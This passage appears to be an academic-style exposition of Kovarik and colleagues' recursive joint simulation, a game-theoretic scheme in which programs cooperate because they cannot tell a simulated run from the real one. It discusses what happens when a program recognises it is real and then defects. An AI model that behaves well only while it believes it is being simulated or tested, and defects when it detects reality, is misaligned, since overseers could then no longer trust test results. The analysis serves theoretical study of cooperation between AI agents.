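Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one. The players in the deepest simulation act first, so they correspond to the first round, and the real players correspond to the last. The chance that there are exactly k layers is

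pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)

and only layer k then counts. In a repeated game with a discount factor of p, the payoff from round k has the same weight, once the weights are scaled to add up to one. Any strategies therefore give the same expected payoffs in both games. It follows that the players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold them down to, provided that p is close enough to 1. This works for any number of players.

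Simulation could even help after the draw, although Kovarik and colleagues don't discuss this. Suppose every layer has its own fair role draw, and Ann's program finds itself outside the building. Going in costs 10 if the fire is real. If it isn't, refusing ends all rescues in the layers above, where Ann expects 45. Her program goes in if

10(1 − p) ≤ 45p, so p ≥ 2/11

which is the same threshold as for repeated fires. Ann's program knows its role but not whether the fire is real, and the second kind of ignorance replaces the first. It doesn't work if every simulation puts Ann outside, because Ben then never has a rescue to withhold. Ann must also have handed the decision to her program before the draw. If she already knows that she is outside a real fire, she has no reason to let a simulated program decide for her.

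Kovarik and colleagues contrast this argument with the one for superrational cooperation. A causal decision theorist could reject the superrational argument but accept this one, because if she is in a simulation, other players will see what she does, and her action will cause them to respond.

### Can a program tell that it is real?

The value of the arrangement depends on programs being unable to tell a simulation from reality. Suppose each real program has an independent probability g of recognising that the fire is real, in which case it refuses to go in. If p is high enough for programs that do not recognise this to cooperate, the arrangement is worth 45(1 − g) to each agent, which falls to zero if real programs always recognise reality.

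Some people argue that no simulation could be conscious, so a conscious agent would know it was real. Kovarik and colleagues answer that AI programs receive their environment as a stream of bits, and in principle a simulation can provide the same stream. They take the practical difficulties of simulation more seriously. In their easiest case, Alice and Bob each want to donate up to $100,000 to a charity, but only if the other gives too. They send programs to a trusted third party, Cecile, who runs the simulations and donates whatever the real programs choose. The programs receive only a list of earlier donations and return a number, so they cannot tell which run is real. If the programs had to pay from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

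Recursive joint simulation also depends on what the programs care about. It is designed for agents that care only about the real world, since they want the real players to cooperate even if they are in a simulation themselves. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined making a villain called Dr Evil cooperate by creating simulated copies of him and threatening to torture them if they refuse. Dr Evil might give in because he could be one of the copies, but the threat would not work on an agent that cared only about the real world.

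Disputes about self-locating probability matter little here, because a program never faces two decisions with the same information. For example, at most one layer in any game has watched exactly four simulations. Most methods of assigning probabilities therefore give the program a 1 − p chance of being real. An exception is the method Kovarik and colleagues call generalised single halfing. If a fair coin decides whether a game lasts one round or two, a first-round player using this method would assign only a one in three chance to a second round. They regard this odd answer as a reason to reject the method, since it arises even in ordinary repeated games.

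### When simulation has a price

If running a simulation lowers a designer's payoff, no designer wants to run one whose result is certain. Suppose the designers in the building example can choose from three programs before the draw: one that always rescues, one that never does, and Oesterheld's simulating program, with e small enough to ignore. Using the simulator lowers a designer's payoff by k. If everyone else simulates, a designer can gain k by switching to the program that always rescues, since the others will still rescue it. But if everyone else always rescues, a designer does better by never rescuing.

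There is an equilibrium in which designers randomise. Let f, a and n be the probabilities of choosing to simulate, always rescue and never rescue. The three programs expect

- simulate: 45(f + a) − k
- always rescue: 50(f + a) − 5
- never rescue: 50a

These are equal when f = 1/10, a = 9/10 − k/5 and n = k/5. Everyone then expects 45 − 10k. If k is 1, designers simulate 10 per cent of the time, always rescue 70 per cent of the time and never rescue 20 per cent of the time, and expect 35. Even a small k reduces the gain a lot, because simulating is worth k only if enough programs never rescue. The gain falls to zero when k reaches 4.5.

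A limited simulation budget can do more harm to cooperation. Suppose the computer can run at most three simulations, and each has an 80 per cent chance of running if the process reaches it. Kovarik and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a game of four rounds with weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. A program that has watched three simulations knows it is real, so it refuses to cooperate, and cooperation fails in every layer, just as it did when everyone knew which fire would be the last. Cooperation is still possible under a limited budget if nobody knows the limit, or in some games with several equilibria.

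In 2023, Kovarik and others studied a different arrangement, in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and then choose the best response. This avoids the endless chain of simulations, but it wouldn't produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the best response to whatever the other player does.

### Outcomes that simulation cannot reach

Simulating a program reveals less than reading it. In the coin-toss deal, suppose Ben's program can run Ann's program but can't read the code that tosses the coin, and the simulated tosses are independent of the real one. If Ben's program is certain to rescue her under the deal, it must do so even when every simulated toss lands tails. A program that never rescues would give the same results in those simulations, so Ann could submit that instead and still be sure of a rescue. They therefore can't sustain this deal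 by simulation alone.

They can if both programs have access to the same coin flip. Ben's program can then check whether Ann's goes in whenever the coin lands heads. Joint simulation provides a similar shared signal, because both programs have access to the number of layers they have simulated. Ann's program could go in when this number is even and stay outside when it is odd. If p is close to 1, even and odd are almost equally likely.

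This explains part of the difference that Kovarik and colleagues describe between the two approaches. Joint simulation reaches every cooperative outcome that players can sustain in a repeated game, while Oesterheld's program reaches only some of them. Kovarik and colleagues know of no full folk theorem for more than two players that uses programs as robust as Oesterheld's. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program comes close, but it needs shared randomness, and players can still gain slightly by cheating.

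Joint simulation makes more outcomes possible, including more bad ones. For example, one player could demand that whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, they defect while the other cooperates, and threaten to defect forever if the other refuses. Kovarik and colleagues expect joint simulation to make people better off in practice, because everyone has to agree to use it and each can insist on gaining from it. Being able to refuse protects Ann and Ben from anything worse than no rescue, but not from an unequal deal.

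Private information may be harder to overcome. Joint simulation is only as powerful as repetition, and Forges (2012) found in *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* that repetition can achieve less than commitment when players have private information. In a class of games that includes contributions to a public good, players can reach every equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated game by making commitments in a single round. Commitments can also reach payoffs that repetition cannot, and the repeated game may have no equilibrium at all. If the same holds for simulated players, Ann and Ben may still need programs that can prove what they know.
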